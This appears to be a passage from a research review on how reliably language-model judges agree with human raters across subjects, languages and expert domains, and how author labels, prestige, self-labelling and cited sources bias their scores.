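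Separate labels helped, but not enough. The Rogan–Gladen interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ showed Gemma ahead but overstated its lead by about 10 points.

Biology was an extreme case. Fiedler also tested mathematics, where the same judge was better and its error rates for the two models didn't clearly differ. Gemma's true lead was 0.3 points. The shared Rogan–Gladen correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, while PPI++ with separate labels put it 0.9 points behind, with an interval that included zero.

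Fiedler recommends estimating the judge's error rates for each model before using one correction for several models. This requires human labels for each model, so an evaluator can't get the full saving in labeling from reusing a correction until the judge has passed this check. The same applies to question category and answer length. An evaluator who wants to use one correction for long and short answers first has to label enough of both to show that the judge has similar error rates on them.

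## Whether a judge is equally reliable on all questions

Developers usually quote one figure for a judge's agreement with people and then use the judge on whatever questions they have. This works only if the judge is about as reliable on those questions as on the ones people labelled. Reliability varies with the difference in quality between the two answers, the subject, the language, and how much people agree with each other. Low agreement in one category can therefore come from disagreement among people rather than from the judge's errors, and those errors are not always caused by bias.

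### How the choice of pairs sets the average

Zheng and colleagues measured how often GPT-4 agreed with people on each pair of models, excluding ties. Agreement was about 70% when the two models were closely matched and nearly 100% when one was far better, so the overall figure of 85% depends on which six models they compared. For example, if half the pairs are close, with 70% agreement, and half are lopsided, with 98%, overall agreement is 84%. A developer comparing this month's version of a chatbot with last month's has mostly close pairs and can expect agreement nearer 70%. People probably agree with each other less on close pairs too, so 70% may be no worse than a person would do.

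MT-Bench is much less informative about categories, because each contains only ten questions. The 859 tie-free votes on first questions average about 107 per category. If those votes were independent, the margin of error around 85% agreement would be about 7 points. But each question has roughly eleven votes, and a judge that misunderstands a question may misjudge several pairs of answers to it. In the worst case, each category provides only ten independent observations, and the margin is 22 points. MT-Bench could therefore show that GPT-4 was close to guessing in a category, but not whether GPT-4 judged writing better than role-play.

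The gap in quality between models also varies by category. Vicuna-13B had a win rate of 47% on science questions and 18% on mathematics, while LLaMA-13B had 7% and 8%. The two models were probably much closer in mathematics, so even a judge equally skilled in both subjects would agree with people less often there. A fair comparison of a judge's reliability across categories needs pairs of answers with similar gaps in quality.

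A small direct test did find a weakness in mathematics. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B to ten mathematics questions, in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 cases. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced the errors to 6. They fell to 3 when GPT-4 solved the problem in a separate prompt, without seeing the two answers, and then received that solution as a reference. So GPT-4 could often solve the problem, but seeing the wrong answers misled it.

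### Questions with one correct answer

People's preferences are a poor standard for questions that most people can't answer. For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) therefore built 350 pairs, each with one objectively correct answer and one wrong answer. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times each and kept those it got right only some of the time. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so a judge can't rely on differences in style between models.

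Each judge sees both orders. If it picks opposite answers, or declares a tie both times, the pair counts as an error. These are the percentages of pairs that some of the judges got right:

| Judge | Knowledge (154 pairs) | Reasoning (98) | Mathematics (56) | Coding (42) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 54% | 75% | 60% | 57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62% | 66% | 66% | 64% | 64% |
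| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49% | 43% | 64% | 26% | 47% |
| Prometheus 2 (8x7B) | 42% | 40% | 50% | 24% | 40% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 68% | 90% | 88% | 100% | 81% |

Tan and colleagues compare these scores with a random baseline of 50%, but a judge that guessed afresh in each order, with no ties, would be right both times on only 25% of pairs. Prometheus 2's 24% on coding is about that level. (Kim and colleagues had left coding and mathematics out of their best-known comparison of the first Prometheus with people.)

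A judge's overall score can hide large differences between subjects. Gemini 1.5 Pro was 38 points better at judging mathematics than code, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about equally good at judging every subject. Reasoning at length helps a model solve puzzles but can't supply facts it never learned. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons this way before answering, got every coding pair right but only two thirds of the knowledge pairs.

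Tan and colleagues also had four of the models solve the questions themselves. Overall, the models were about as accurate at judging as at solving. GPT-4o scored 57% as a judge and 55% as a solver, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64% and 65%. In mathematics, however, all four models judged better than they solved, by 5 to 27 points. In coding they judged worse than they solved, by 14 to 38 points, so a model that can write a correct program may still miss a bug in a program it is judging. The coding figures are rough because they come from only 42 pairs.

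Judges also had trouble spotting the kinds of mistakes they make themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 64% to 45% when the researchers built the pairs from its own right and wrong answers. A preference for its own writing can't explain the drop, because it wrote both answers in each pair.

### How much the ranking of judges changes

By spring 2026, the best of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested had almost solved JudgeBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the correct labels on 96.4% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.6 on 95.6%. These raw figures may be slightly high, because Gemini's kappa of 0.841 corresponds to about 92% agreement on evenly split labels. They also aren't comparable with the table above. GPT-4o scored 67% in this study, probably because the researchers took one verdict per pair and didn't require the judge to be right in both orders.

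Norman and colleagues report one score per benchmark, so their results can't show whether knowledge is still the weakest category. They do show how differently the same judges perform on different benchmarks. The ranks below follow kappa:

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench | Raw agreement on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 1 | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 95.6% |
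| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 13 | 12 | 79.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 20 | 17 | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 18 | 18 | 66.7% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17 | 5 | 10 | 86.8% |

Llama 3.3 70B ranks 5th on MT-Bench and MiniMax M2.7 ranks 17th, so someone who used MT-Bench to choose a judge for checking facts would prefer Llama. That would be a serious mistake, because MiniMax's kappa on JudgeBench is 0.43 higher. The ranks do exaggerate the change between the two benchmarks, since the judges are only 0.035 apart in kappa on MT-Bench.

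Position bias also varies with the questions. Norman and colleagues measured it in 16 judges, and the median share of verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share was 8% on MT-Bench and 25% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had lower shares on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

### Medicine and law

Model judges often agree less with specialists than with ordinary users. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare answers to 25 requests in each field. A model judge agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64%. Specialists don't always agree with each other either, and the experts in *GDPval* did so only 71% of the time.

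More recent medical studies suggest that agreement depends heavily on how much interpretation a task requires. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks such as extracting information from records, and 0.64 to 0.79 on summaries and reports. On complex reasoning, models agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports the same for a large set of medical conversations, where both kinds of agreement range from 55% to 75%.

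At the other extreme, *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) compared GPT-5.4-mini with trained annotators on 3,864 specific rubric items. The judge and annotators agreed on 95.4% of items overall and on more than 91% in every task type and criterion category. All the answers came from one model, so this doesn't show how well the judge would do on answers from other models. *MKA* attributes its raters' near-perfect agreement to similarly specific criteria, which ask for objective checks such as whether a computed value is right.

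Judges also err in different directions on different tasks, which the difficulty of the task can't fully explain. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested three proprietary models as judges on five clinical tasks. On one set of cases, Claude agreed with physicians more often than physicians agreed with each other (82% compared with 77%), but no model matched physicians on all five tasks. Claude was the harshest of the three on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, giving an average score of 71% where physicians gave 88%, but the most lenient on emergency-room cases. GPT-5 was the most generous on the journal's cases but scored another set 15 points below the physicians. Pooling the tasks would cancel some of these errors and make a judge look better calibrated than it is on any one task.

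The best medical evidence on pairwise comparison comes from *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 149 physicians compared answers to real clinical questions in their own specialties, without knowing which of four AI systems had written each answer. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the same pairs. The judges generally agreed with the physicians on the best system but not on the order of the rest.

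Kendall's tau between each judge's ranking of the four systems and the physicians' ranking, averaged over five criteria, was −0.20 for GPT-5.5, 0.27 for Claude and 0.47 for Gemini. Four systems form six pairs, so five criteria give 30 orderings. The correlations imply that GPT-5.5 matched the physicians on 12 of the 30, Claude on 19 and Gemini on 22. Random guessing would match 15 on average. Combining the three judges gave a tau of −0.07, which implies 14 matches.

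Some of these mismatches mean little, since physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally on accuracy. The physicians also agreed with each other only 74% to 77% of the time, with a weighted kappa between 0.09 and 0.38. OpenEvidence, the company behind the top-rated system, supplied the questions and sent out the survey, which is a reason for caution about the system's top rating but matters less for how well the judges matched the physicians.

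Results in law are just as mixed. *LEXam* (2025) compared a panel of models with three experts in Swiss law on open exam questions. The experts had a weighted kappa of 0.49 with each other, and the panel passed Calderon and colleagues' replacement test with no margin in its favour. In *AppellateGen* (2026), four legal experts reviewed 50 appeal cases. The judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.77 for verdict consistency and 0.45 for factual consistency. A judge can therefore be fairly good on one criterion and weak on another for the same documents. *AI Consilium* (2026) concludes that developers in medicine should check a judge against physicians separately on each criterion.

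*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gives a clearer example of bias. GPT-4o graded other models' answers to a Polish legal exam, using the official criteria and the correct analysis. It scored every answer higher than the examining committee did and overlooked many weaknesses the committee had noted. The study covered only a few answers, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Equal leniency towards every answer wouldn't change which one wins a comparison, but it could let a failing answer pass.

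### Other languages

Developers have the least evidence about judges' reliability in languages where human raters are hardest to find. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched a large archive of language-technology papers and found 650 that mentioned model judges. Only 33 of them used the judges in multilingual work or for languages with little training data. The survey found inconsistent results and a tendency to trust the judges too much.

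Researchers can check a judge's consistency across languages without human labels, because translating a question and its answers shouldn't change which answer is better. A reliable judge should therefore give the same verdict in every language. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), GPT-4o was the most consistent judge, but its best Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was only 0.54. Its kappa was 0.32 on another dataset, where it gave grades instead of yes-or-no verdicts. An inconsistent verdict isn't always the judge's error, because a bad translation can change an answer's quality.

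*When Languages Disagree* (2026) measured one judge's accuracy and its consistency across languages on six translated datasets. The judge's verdicts were most consistent on hard exam questions (kappa 0.55), where it was right only 56% of the time and often made the same mistake in every language. On story endings, it was right 74% of the time, with a kappa of 0.24.

Agreement between model judges and people can differ little between widely used languages. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* reports disagreement counts that imply 96.1% agreement in English and 94.7% in Chinese. For Bengali, *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025) used a model judge and a professional lawyer to rate answers to 50 legal questions. Both ranked the same model last, but the model that the model judge rated highest came second in the lawyer's ratings. This gives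 some reassurance that a model judge can detect large differences between models, but little that it can detect small ones.

### Items on which people disagree

A judge can seem to outperform people on questions that divide them. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts on 68% of verdicts about pairs of research reports, while the experts agreed with each other on 58%. The comparison used only ten pairs, and the 95% interval for the judge is 54% to 80%, so chance could explain the difference.

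He and colleagues found two other ways such a lead can appear. They studied ratings of single texts instead of pairs: summaries of code, notes programmers write to explain a change, and code rated for readability. They grouped the items by how closely the human raters agreed, then compared the judge with people within each group.

The usual comparison between a model judge and human raters is unfair to the humans. Researchers score the judge against the median of several people's ratings, in which individual quirks partly cancel, but they score people against one another's single ratings. For each rater, He et al. instead take the median of the other raters' scores and measure how well that rater matches it.

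Raters scored 200 contested notes on how well they explained the reason for a change. GPT-4 agreed with the median rating at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63, while the raters agreed with each other at only 0.40. But a held-out rater agreed with the median of the others at 0.57, which narrowed the gap to 0.06, small enough to be due to chance.

The other problem comes from choosing items because people disagreed on them. Suppose two people vote on many pairs of answers, and an analyst keeps only the pairs on which they voted differently. On those pairs, the two people agree 0% of the time. Any third verdict has to match exactly one of them, so even a coin toss agrees with individual people 50% of the time and appears to beat people by 50 points.

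He and colleagues found this effect in the code summaries. On contested items, GPT-4-turbo's ratings of whether a summary covered the important content agreed with the human median at 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python. Held-out people scored about zero, so GPT-4-turbo still led against the fairer baseline. The researchers then put a person in the judge's place and classed items as contested based on how much the other two raters disagreed. That person had a lead of 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python, while GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same test was smaller (0.26 and 0.30).

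The selection effect also works in reverse. If an analyst keeps only items on which everyone agreed, human agreement is perfect by construction, so any judge looks worse by comparison. He and colleagues checked this for the programmers' notes by letting the other raters decide which notes were clear-cut. A held-out person then scored 0.93 on one criterion and 0.76 on the other, and GPT-4 still scored significantly lower on both. Errors on clear-cut items are stronger evidence against a judge than disagreement on contested ones, because people's differing opinions can't explain them.

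Newer models didn't consistently do better. Across all the Java summaries, Claude Opus 4.8's agreement with the human median on content was 0.59, compared with 0.84 for a held-out person. He and colleagues also use a scale on which 0 matches a scorer that ignores the text and 1 matches a person. On this scale, Opus 4.8's conciseness ratings scored 0.32 for Python summaries but −0.32 for Java summaries, where they were worse than those of a scorer that ignores the text.

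### Agreement on qualities but not on the winner

People can agree on the strengths of two answers and still disagree about which is better. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven people to compare the answers in 23 cases, both on single attributes such as clarity or level of detail and overall. Pairs of raters agreed on 92.3% of the attribute comparisons but on only 62.1% of the overall winners. The researchers had picked 21 of the cases because model judges disagreed on them, so 62.1% is probably lower than usual.

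The main study used 21 model judges, 87 attributes and about 50,000 pairs. In one example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable verdict on insight found the first more insightful. Across the 19 judges without severe position bias, when two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons. This figure excludes comparisons where a judge gave no definite answer or changed its answer when the order of the pair was reversed, which removes many of the hard cases.

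The average also obscures low agreement on the attributes that matter most for factual questions. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64% of the time and on which had the correct final answer 66% of the time, compared with 92% for harmfulness. Disagreements over exam questions are therefore often about the facts, whereas those over workout plans may reflect different priorities.

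Cao and colleagues measured each judge's priorities by fitting the attribute weights that best predicted its overall verdicts. A judge's weights were stable when the researchers split its data in half, but they differed from those of other judges. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

### Which causes of low agreement are bias

Low agreement in a category can mean that the judge lacks the knowledge, that people disagree with each other, or that the judge weighs qualities differently from the labellers. An evaluator can partly tell these causes apart by giving the judge a reference answer, collecting a second human verdict, and asking about one attribute at a time.

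When people disagree about which answer is better, even an unbiased judge will disagree with some of them. If 60 of 100 qualified people prefer answer A, a judge that chooses A will disagree with 40 of them without making a mistake. Low agreement on such a question is probably due more to the question than to the judge, unless a held-out person agrees with the others clearly more often than the judge does.

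Missing knowledge causes real errors, and a reference answer should remove many of them, as it did when GPT-4 graded mathematics. If the errors are scattered, the judge is unreliable in that category but not biased. They may not stay scattered, though, because a judge that can't tell which answer is right has to choose on some other basis. The rise in order-dependent verdicts on JudgeBench suggests that it often chooses by position. If it chooses by length or confident tone instead, it will tend to err in favour of one kind of answer even after the order is swapped.

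Different weights on qualities such as empathy and correctness are the most direct source of bias, provided there is a standard to compare them with. A judge that puts empathy above correctness would too often choose a kind but wrong answer when comparing medical advice. The same weights might be what users want for messages to someone who is grieving.

Cao and colleagues tested how much the weights matter by keeping each judge's attribute verdicts and learning new weights from reference labels. Average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0% on pairs held back from training, and all 21 judges improved. The new weights removed about a sixth of the disagreement. The remaining disagreement could come from wrong attribute verdicts, inconsistent labels, or priorities that a fixed set of weights can't express.

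## Whether judges favour answers by their source

Even a judge that knows the subject, and weighs an answer's qualities as people do, could still prefer an answer because of who wrote it. The source can affect a verdict in three ways:

- The prompt states the source, in an author line, a filename or a label such as "written by an expert". A change in score or verdict that comes only from the stated source is a label effect.
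- The style of the text gives the source away. A judge shows self-preference if it favours text by itself or its model family, even when no label names the author.
- The answer cites an authority, such as a newspaper or a government agency, in support of its claims.

Label effects are the easiest to test, although labelled sets that leave out the authors' names can't reveal them. In a counterfactual test, researchers give the judge the same text under a different author's name and see whether the score changes. Like the order swap, this test needs no human verdicts, because the name doesn't affect the quality of the text.

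### The same paper from different universities

Most of these tests use scientific papers, because journals and conferences have begun to use language models in peer review. Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, gave nine models 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference that accepted half of them and rejected the rest. Each prompt named one invented author at one university. The researchers picked eight universities that rank high in public league tables and eight that rank lower, and combined each with a male and a female name. This gave 16 author profiles in each group, and so 16 × 16 = 256 comparisons per paper.

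They recorded two kinds of rating. The final rating is the whole number from 1 to 10 that the model gives. The expected rating also uses the probability that the model assigned to every other number:

$$\bar r = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i)$$

Suppose a judge gives a paper a 6 with probability 0.70 and a 7 with probability 0.30 when the author is at a famous university. When the author is at an obscure one, the probabilities are 0.74 and 0.26. The final rating is 6 both times, but the expected rating falls from 6.30 to 6.26.

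These are the results for some of the judges on accepted papers. Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons in which the higher-ranked university did better, the lower-ranked one did better, or they tied:

| Judge | Final rating | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 4.3 / 1.5 / 94.2 | 68.6 / 26.6 / 4.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7 / 1.1 / 97.2 | 56.8 / 27.7 / 15.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 12.8 / 9.4 / 77.8 | 53.0 / 44.1 / 2.9 |
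| QwQ 32B | 22.7 / 9.8 / 67.5 | 49.8 / 29.6 / 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2 / 7.4 / 67.4 | |

All nine judges favoured the higher-ranked universities. Ministral's final ratings look almost neutral, with 94.2% ties, but its expected ratings favoured the higher-ranked university in 68.6% of comparisons. Macharla Vasu and colleagues call this a hidden bias and suggest later training masks a preference the model still has. Rounding is a simpler explanation, since a small preference mostly disappears when the judge has to give a whole number.

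The 68.6% also counts a lead of 0.01 points the same as a lead of a full point, so it shows that the leaning is consistent but not that it is large. The final ratings are a better measure of its size. If every win is by one point, the higher-ranked universities gained an average of about 0.03 points from Ministral and 0.18 from Gemini.

Small gains can still change decisions about borderline papers. When the author was at a higher-ranked university, QwQ 32B's ratings lifted 21.4% of the rejected papers above the acceptance threshold and pushed 3.2% of the accepted papers below it. When the author was at a lower-ranked university, the figures were 17.5% and 7.9%. The university's name therefore made a difference of 4 to 5 percentage points. Every model also tended to rate a paper higher if its author had 100 publications at leading venues instead of none. The effect of the author's gender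 was smaller, and its direction varied between models.

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, studied one model in much more detail. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, act as editor and reviewer for ten papers from a leading general science journal. They combined 40 invented names with four real universities, pairing Harvard with Bridgewater State University and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus, so that each famous university had a little-known counterpart in the same state. Running each combination 50 times per paper gave 80,000 responses per prompt. They also collected 500 responses per prompt for papers without a named author, which brought the total across five prompts to 402,500.

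The editor scored papers from the two little-known universities 1.0% lower, and the reviewer scored them 0.6% lower. The editor marked them down in the physical, biological and social sciences. The reviewer also recommended rejecting them more often, by 0.5 percentage points, but the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.045). Average scores differed by 0.3% or less by gender and race. However, relative to men at the same universities, women scored lower at the little-known universities than at the famous ones.

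The main counter-evidence is *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), which found no effect of affiliation when two open models reviewed 165 papers. Qwen2.5-VL gave an average score of 7.44 to papers with prestigious affiliations and 7.38 to papers with invented, modest-sounding ones. Pixtral Large gave averages of 7.13 and 7.08, respectively.

These gaps are 0.8% and 0.7% of the score, about as large as the ones Howell and colleagues found. The two studies therefore differ less in the size of the effect than in whether it is distinguishable from zero, which takes a very large number of responses to establish. Alharbi's judges were also poorly suited to detecting the effect, since judges that hardly react to a paper's quality may not react much to its author either. When they read only the text, they gave rejected, borderline and accepted papers almost the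 same average score, between 7.0 and 7.2, while human reviewers' averages ran from 3.4 to 6.8.

Prestige effects also appear outside machine-learning papers. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, collected 27,090 evaluations of economics submissions. Their model could tell good papers from bad ones, but it also rated papers higher when they carried the name of an elite institution than when they were anonymous.

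### A filename as the only difference

Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, ran the simplest test, on three current models: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Popov used four texts written without help from a language model and never put online: an exam answer on economics, an assignment for a teaching certificate, an overview of junior chess in Wales and part of a popular book. Each model scored the quality of the writing from 0 to 10, to one decimal place. Only the filename changed. It was either "Document.md" or that name with "from_Sergey", "from_Chen", "from_ChatGPT", "from_Claude" or "from_Gemini" added. Popov repeated each combination of model, text and filename 152 times, which gave 10,944 scores.

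Popov reports differences between groups of labels. They imply the following average changes from the plain filename:

| Judge | "Sergey" | "Chen" | Its own company's model | The two rival models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.18 | +0.28 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.09 | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.18 |

All three judges scored a text higher when its filename included a person's name. A model's name lowered the scores from Sol and Argon but raised Sonnet's. No change was larger than 0.3 points, and the scores for "Sergey" and "Chen" differed by 0.05 or less.

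The averages look much more reassuring than the results for single documents. Argon's scores for "Chen" were 0.05 below its scores for "Sergey" on average, but this is how they compared on each text:

| Text | "Chen" minus "Sergey" | Persistent part | Document-specific part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam answer | +0.24 | −0.05 | +0.29 |
| Chess overview | +0.01 | −0.05 | +0.06 |
| Assignment | −0.11 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
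| Book extract | −0.35 | −0.05 | −0.30 |

With 152 repetitions, the standard errors are only 0.02 to 0.04, so chance can't explain the results for the exam answer and the book extract. The effect of the name "Claude" on Sonnet's scores varied even more. Compared with the rival models' names, it raised the exam answer's score by 0.75 points and lowered the book extract's by 0.56.

The last two columns of the table split the effect into two parts. If $q_d$ is the judge's average score for document $d$, its score under label $l$ is

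$$s_{dl} = q_d + p_l + c_{dl} + \text{noise}$$

Here $p_l$ is the persistent bias, the amount that a label adds to every document. The document-specific bias $c_{dl}$ is the extra amount it adds to or takes from one document, and it averages zero over all of them. Popov calculates how much of the variation due to labels is persistent:

$$\text{persistent share} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{\operatorname{Var}(p) + \operatorname{Var}(c)}$$

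On the four texts, the share was 57% for Sol, 19% for Sonnet and 62% for Argon. These figures are unreliable because four texts are too few, and the 95% interval for Sonnet ran from about 10% to 88%. Popov therefore ran a second study, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each wrote texts for the same 30 briefs. The three judges scored these 90 texts under eight filenames, 12 times each. The shares were similar, at 64%, 18% and 63%, with intervals of 13 points or less.

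More than four fifths of the label effect in Sonnet's scores therefore depends on which text carries the label. A test that reports only a name's average effect would miss most of it. Correcting the average wouldn't help, because adding 0.05 points to every text labelled "Chen" would make Argon's score for the exam answer less fair.

The way the judge receives the text also matters, so a developer can't assume that a result from one setup will hold in another. Popov had to put the filename into the prompt because the service used to reach the models cut off the names of uploaded files. Sonnet gave the exam answer 0.69 points more under Claude's name than under the plain filename. In a smaller check through Anthropic's own software, the difference was 0.01 with the text in the prompt and −0.28 with an uploaded file.

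### When the effect depends on the topic

Larger effects appear on political questions. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten descriptions of the statement's author, for a total of 192,000 ratings. When the prompt named no author, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writer and judge.

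All four models agreed less with statements attributed to "a person from China" than with the same statements attributed to "a person". The label affected DeepSeek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model, the most. Compared with statements without a named author, its agreement fell by 6 points overall and by 24 points on international politics, where the agreement of OpenAI's o3-mini fell by less than 3 points. On the war in Gaza, however, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese authors than with those without a named author.

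Describing the author of a statement can change what a judge assesses. DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence an agreement rating of 85% when it was attributed to "a person", and based the rating on how coherent the argument was. It gave the same statement 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China", on the assumption that a Chinese author would support Beijing's position. The size of the effect may differ for judges of chatbot answers, because these ratings measure agreement rather than quality and most such judges deal with less political material.

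### Telling a judge that the text is its own

A label such as "Claude" carries a company's reputation and, for a Claude model, also identifies the text as its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by leaving out all model names. It also avoided differences in writing style by having each of ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, pick 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. Each model did this 30 times, and the ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

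For each judge, the researchers formed 40 pairs, each with one of the judge's own selections and one of another model's that the judge had scored about the same without labels. The judge then scored each selection twice, once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, while the actual source of the selection changed the score by only 0.02. Six of the ten judges both raised scores for "own" and lowered them for "other". Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for "own", and GPT-5.5 only lowered them for "other". In a second test with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

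Other studies don't find such a consistent advantage. Three of Germani and Spitale's four models agreed less with a statement when the prompt named them as its author. In Popov's second study, Argon scored its own company's text 0.16 points higher under its own name than under a rival's, but for Sol and Sonnet the difference was only 0.02. The wording of the label and the question may explain part of the disagreement, since "your own selection" addresses the judge directly and a filename doesn't. A developer who has a model assess its own drafts still has good reason not to tell it who wrote them.

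### Self-preference without a label

Self-preference is harder to measure than a label effect, because a judge may score its own company's text highly for the good reason that the text is better. Popov's second study deals with this by using the other judges as a check. It estimates how generous each judge is and how well each company's model writes, using only scores in which the judge and the writer come from different companies. Adding the two gives a predicted score for a judge on its own company's texts. These are the differences between the actual and predicted scores, all under the plain filename:

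| Judge | Actual minus predicted score | Briefs with a positive difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | 29 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | 5 of 30 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | 30 of 30 |

Sol and Argon favoured their own company's writing, while Sonnet marked down its own company's. Each judge's leaning is very consistent across briefs and larger than most of the average label effects in the first study. With only three companies, though, one unusual combination of judge and writer can distort all three results. The method also can't distinguish a judge's preference for its own style from a view of good writing that it happens to share with the writer.

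Chae and colleagues found no self-preference on average once they removed the labels. Seven of their ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores, but a few had made better selections. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored its own selections 1.09 points above the rest, and nearly every other judge also ranked those selections among the best. After adjusting for such differences in quality and leaving out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, they estimated self-preference at 0.003 points.

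This result is compatible with Popov's, because the selections contained no writing by the judges and so gave them little style to recognise. There were also large differences between judges around the average. When the researchers let the leaning vary by judge, its standard deviation was 0.4 to 0.6 points on the seven-point scale, so some judges favoured themselves and others did the opposite.

Self-preference in pairwise verdicts also varies from judge to judge. In *UDA* (2025), several models judged pairs of answers to difficult chatbot questions. Some rated their own answers higher than the other judges did and some rated them lower, with biases from −38% to +90%. An evaluator would need to test a particular judge to find out whether it favours its own company's answers.

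### Authorities cited inside an answer

An answer can also seem more credible because it cites a source, for example by attributing a figure to a health ministry. In the closest test, *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied how 13 open models choose between two conflicting facts. They used fictional people, places and organisations, so the models couldn't know the right answer. Two tables gave different values for one detail, such as a person's nationality, and each table named an invented source. The researchers measured how much adding the sources changed the probability of each answer, with the tables in both orders.

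All 13 models preferred a fact with a source to the same fact marked "No source available". Eleven preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. But repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse these preferences.

Trusting a civil registry over an anonymous account is sensible when nothing else separates two claims, but it becomes a problem when a model judges two chatbot answers, because a chatbot can invent a citation. A judge that favours an answer for naming an authority, without checking what the authority published, gives an advantage to the answer that cites most confidently. Schuster and colleagues asked their models for facts rather than for judgements of answers, so we still don't know how large this advantage is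 in pairwise judging.

### From single scores to pairwise verdicts

In most of these experiments, the judge scores one text at a time. If a pairwise verdict follows the higher of two scores, the labels can bias it only by shifting the two scores by different amounts. A judge that adds 0.2 points for any human name will therefore not favour either of two answers with human names, except through the part of the bias that varies by document.

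When the labels differ, a small shift in scores can decide many close comparisons. On average, Argon scored a text 0.26 points higher with "Sergey" in the filename than with a rival model's name. Its repeated scores for the same text and label had a standard deviation of about 0.26, so the difference between two such scores has one of about 0.37. If two answers are equally good, the one labelled "Sergey" should therefore win with probability

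$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.26}{0.37}\right) \approx 0.76$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A bias of less than 3% of the scale would give one side about three quarters of the wins. This is only a rough guide, since judges don't always reach the same conclusion by comparing as by scoring, and a clear difference in quality would outweigh the label.

Forcing a model to choose between two people can reveal a preference that doesn't show when it decides about each person separately. In *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026), five models played a professor who receives requests for articles, data or a CV. They approved every request when they saw one at a time. When they had to choose between a person from a richer region and one from a poorer region, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the person from the poorer region 75% to 87% of the time.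 Two small open models did so only 15% and 30% of the time.

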